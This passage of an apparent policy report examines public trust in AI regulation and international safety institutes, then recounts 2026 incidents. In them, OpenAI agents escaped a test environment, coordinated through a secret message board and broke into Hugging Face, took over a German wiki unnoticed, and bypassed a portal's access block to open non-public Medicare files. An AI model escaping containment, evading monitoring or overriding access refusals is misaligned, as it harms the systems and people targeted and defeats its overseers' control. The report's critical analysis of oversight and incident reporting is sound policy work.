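American polls that put the question differently also give mixed results. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Most of those who did pick an option chose a multinational partnership or a public-private one, but a public-private partnership could be entirely American. In a poll reported in Fathom's *AI Governance*, 49% preferred international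 coordination on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks), and 41% wanted the United States to keep full control.

### Whom people trust

The Melbourne survey also asked how much confidence people had in various institutions to develop and use AI in the public's interest. Universities and healthcare organisations did best, with 78% to 88% of people expressing moderate or high confidence. National governments did worse than big technology companies, with 58% compared with 64% in advanced economies and 65% compared with 84% in emerging economies. The list did not include an international body.

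Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The figure for people's own governments was 55% (Poushter, Corichi and Fagan, 2025).

Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), which surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries, found a different order. A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The earlier survey covered different countries, so these results do not show that trust shifted from the EU to China.

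The Next Web (2026) reported another Pew survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly.

People are much more likely to trust a country to regulate AI if they like that country. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey in 2025, the figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. Few of these people can have compared the American and Chinese records on AI regulation, so many were probably giving their general opinion of each country.

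Only 13% of Americans trust China to regulate AI, which could make cooperation between rivals less reassuring than it should be. If a Chinese laboratory confirmed an American company's safety claim, experts would find that unusually convincing, because the laboratory would have every reason to look for faults. But many Americans might ignore the confirmation, or even become more suspicious of the company.

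### Does an international body's approval change minds?

Political scientists have studied a similar question about war. In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect*, Chapman and Reiter examined how American presidents' approval ratings changed during international disputes between 1945 and 2001. Approval usually rises when a president uses force, and it rose by up to 9 points more when the Security Council supported the action.

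The Council's support may not have caused all of this difference. The Council is more likely to back a response to obvious aggression, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and Americans would probably have supported one anyway. Chapman and Reiter adjusted for many other influences, but they could not assign the Council's support at random.

An experiment can avoid this problem because researchers choose who hears about an endorsement. Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, ran one about a hypothetical American use of force and found evidence that endorsements by international institutions affect public support. Most voters cannot judge whether a war is wise, and they may suspect that the president is overselling it. As the title suggests, approval from an institution the president does not control then works like a second doctor's opinion.

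Most voters cannot judge whether an AI model is safe either, so a second opinion might work in the same way. But an endorsement from the Network might change fewer minds than one from the Security Council, which is famous and whose approval is hard to get because it includes America's rivals. Few people have heard of the Network, and most of its members are on friendly terms.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an international body's backing changes what people believe about an AI system. Lundgren and Tallberg tested which rules people preferred, but did not tell anyone that a particular body had approved a model. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early American experiment that tested messages about an AI arms race. Most of the messages changed opinions little, though one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more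 in military AI.

A useful experiment would vary the quality of the check as well as who made it. Researchers could tell everyone that a national institute had found a model safe. They could tell one group that a foreign institute had repeated the test and got the same result, and another group that it had only attended a meeting about the test. If both messages raised confidence equally, people would be responding to the foreign institute's name rather than its work.

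### More trust without better checks

Trust is what people believe about a system or an institution, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that belief. The two can differ widely. In surveys of about 4,000 people in CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, respondents consistently said that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives could. This finding reflects politicians' reputations, but it doesn't show that chatbots would govern well.

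In the Melbourne study, people who thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate were much more likely to trust AI (correlation 0.67). Yet 83% of respondents did not know of any law or policy in their country that applied to AI. Many of those who trust AI because they think the safeguards are adequate must therefore be guessing what the safeguards are.

Suppose one model in five has a dangerous flaw. If a test catches half of those flaws and never fails a safe model, a model that passes has about an 11% chance of having a flaw, down from 20%. If the test catches nine flaws in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. If it catches none, the chance stays at 20%, even if ten governments announce the result together. People whom the announcement makes more confident are worse informed than before.

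The Melbourne survey found that 83% of people would be more willing to trust an AI system that followed international standards, compared with 74% for one assured by an independent third party. But a company can claim to follow a standard when nobody has checked. Americans may give independent checks more weight, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which they preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' own assessments, and even to government testing.

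Research on whether certification labels increase trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, reviews studies in which seals of approval increased trust in shopping websites and others, including one on AI certificates, that found no effect. Another study described a tipping point below which labels increase trust and above which they make no further difference. If that is right, labels would increase trust most for the least trustworthy AI systems.

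*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) recommends independent certification, as in food safety and finance. It argues that AI companies' internal safety work cannot earn "well-founded trust" because outsiders cannot verify the results. This is a good argument for outside checks, but certifying finished products would have done little about the worst incidents of 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models.

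### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a closed test environment, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The models' only route out was an internal service that downloaded software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face.

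OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI could have anticipated such an incident, because it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from test environments.

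The public therefore first heard about the attack from the victim. OpenAI explained at a security conference on 5 August that its agents had coordinated through a secret message board, and it published its full report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, both independent American research groups, published their own analysis of how the agents had worked together. Their analysis gave readers more reason to believe OpenAI's account, but it was not part of any arrangement between governments.

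Companies' legal duties to report AI incidents differ from place to place. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and California's reporting law covers only certain kinds. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the worst ones within two days.

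Another incident shows that officials may learn of a problem through such a rule while the public learns little. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and the public found out from two independent researchers, who discovered two months of the agents' activity by searching the open web, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. OpenAI's monitoring had not caught it. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

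### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files.

Australian ministers later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what happened next. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June instead of 18 June.

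| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
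| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face. It then waited about four weeks to tell Australia, and sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public. When it published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks.

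The delay left the portal open to other attackers. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the breach was "not super-sophisticated", so someone with worse intentions might have managed it too. If OpenAI had called the agency on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same speed, it could have closed the portal about a month earlier.

Australian officials were also slow to tell the public. On 18 September, Services Australia's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The portal had already been offline for three days, so there was less reason to keep the flaw secret until it was fixed, though he may have worried about similar flaws elsewhere. The minister's staff were also anxious that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did.

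Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September, more than three months after it happened. His deputy, Richard Marles, wanted to "reassure the Australian public" that the breach's impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

This was the kind of public assurance that joint testing is supposed to support, and it was better than many. Investigators could disprove its claim that there was no sign the agent had seen patients' records. The agency could also check OpenAI's account against its own logs, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, was helping with a forensic investigation. The government's earlier internal briefing was less careful. It said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed "data", although OpenAI had already admitted that the agent had read internal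 program files.

### The parliamentary hearing

Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it was better to give a warning based on partial information.

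Most worryingly, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was using about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search its records for more incidents. No government institute could easily do this search itself, because OpenAI owns the records, which total about 50 million gigabytes.

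Much of the detail the public now has came out through domestic politics. The hearing let Australians hear the company questioned in public, and the documents released in November at the request of an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, let them check what their own officials had done.

It is unclear how the episode affected public opinion. A JWS Research survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity, but it took place in August, before the public knew about the Medicare incident.

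### What the institutes did and could have done

Australia's AI Safety Institute did not help discover or stop the breach. Services Australia had not contacted the institute by 19 September, four days after confirming the flaw. That afternoon a member of the minister's staff suggested briefing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted the agency soon afterwards.

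Leaving the institute out at first did little practical harm, since security engineers fix website vulnerabilities. But the institute was better placed to ask why the agent had ignored a refusal and whether other models would do the same. As a member of the Network, it could also have asked foreign institutes whether they had seen similar behaviour. By then AISI had investigated the attacks by agents in its own tests.

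The published account of the documents doesn't mention the Network. Its members may have discussed the breach privately, but nothing public suggests they warned Australia. The Network's joint exercises and guidance did not give members a way to pass on urgent news.

The British and American institutes had worked closely with OpenAI for two years. If OpenAI had told either of them on 12 August, and its agreements had allowed them to pass the news on, Australia could have heard up to 29 days sooner. Keeping a list of people to call in each member country would be cheaper than another joint test and would have been more useful in this case.

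A faster route could not have helped during the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and neither could a legal deadline for reporting. Better monitoring at OpenAI was the only obvious way to shorten that period. An Australian rule like the EU's 15-day one, if it had covered this breach, would have required OpenAI to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. A two-day rule would have made the deadline 14 August.

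On the public evidence, existing cooperation between governments did not give people in any country an earlier warning of these incidents. Hugging Face's announcement probably did more for Australia than any institute did, because it led to the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach. The case that cooperation made warnings more accurate is slightly stronger. On 28 September, AISI published evidence that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets in simulations. This showed that such behaviour was not confined to a few past accidents, but it came after Albanese had told Australians about the Medicare breach.

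The institutes did not design their testing to detect a company's agents loose on the internet, so it would be unfair to call the testing useless. But a minister could not honestly have cited membership of the Network as a reason to expect a prompt warning.

### What changed afterwards

Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related security incidents, and began reviewing its computer systems. The minister responsible for Services Australia, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's statistics to move to a better-protected website. The government also considered making companies report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

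OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands what happened. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company also monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon told the inquiry that this had let OpenAI alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

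That is a large improvement on 83 days, though it is only one case and the figure comes from the company. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their incident channel in the same month that Australia learned of the Medicare breach, but Australia is not part of it. Most of the improvements since the breach have come from one company and one national government, so a country without a reporting law still depends on OpenAI to notice an incident and decide to call.
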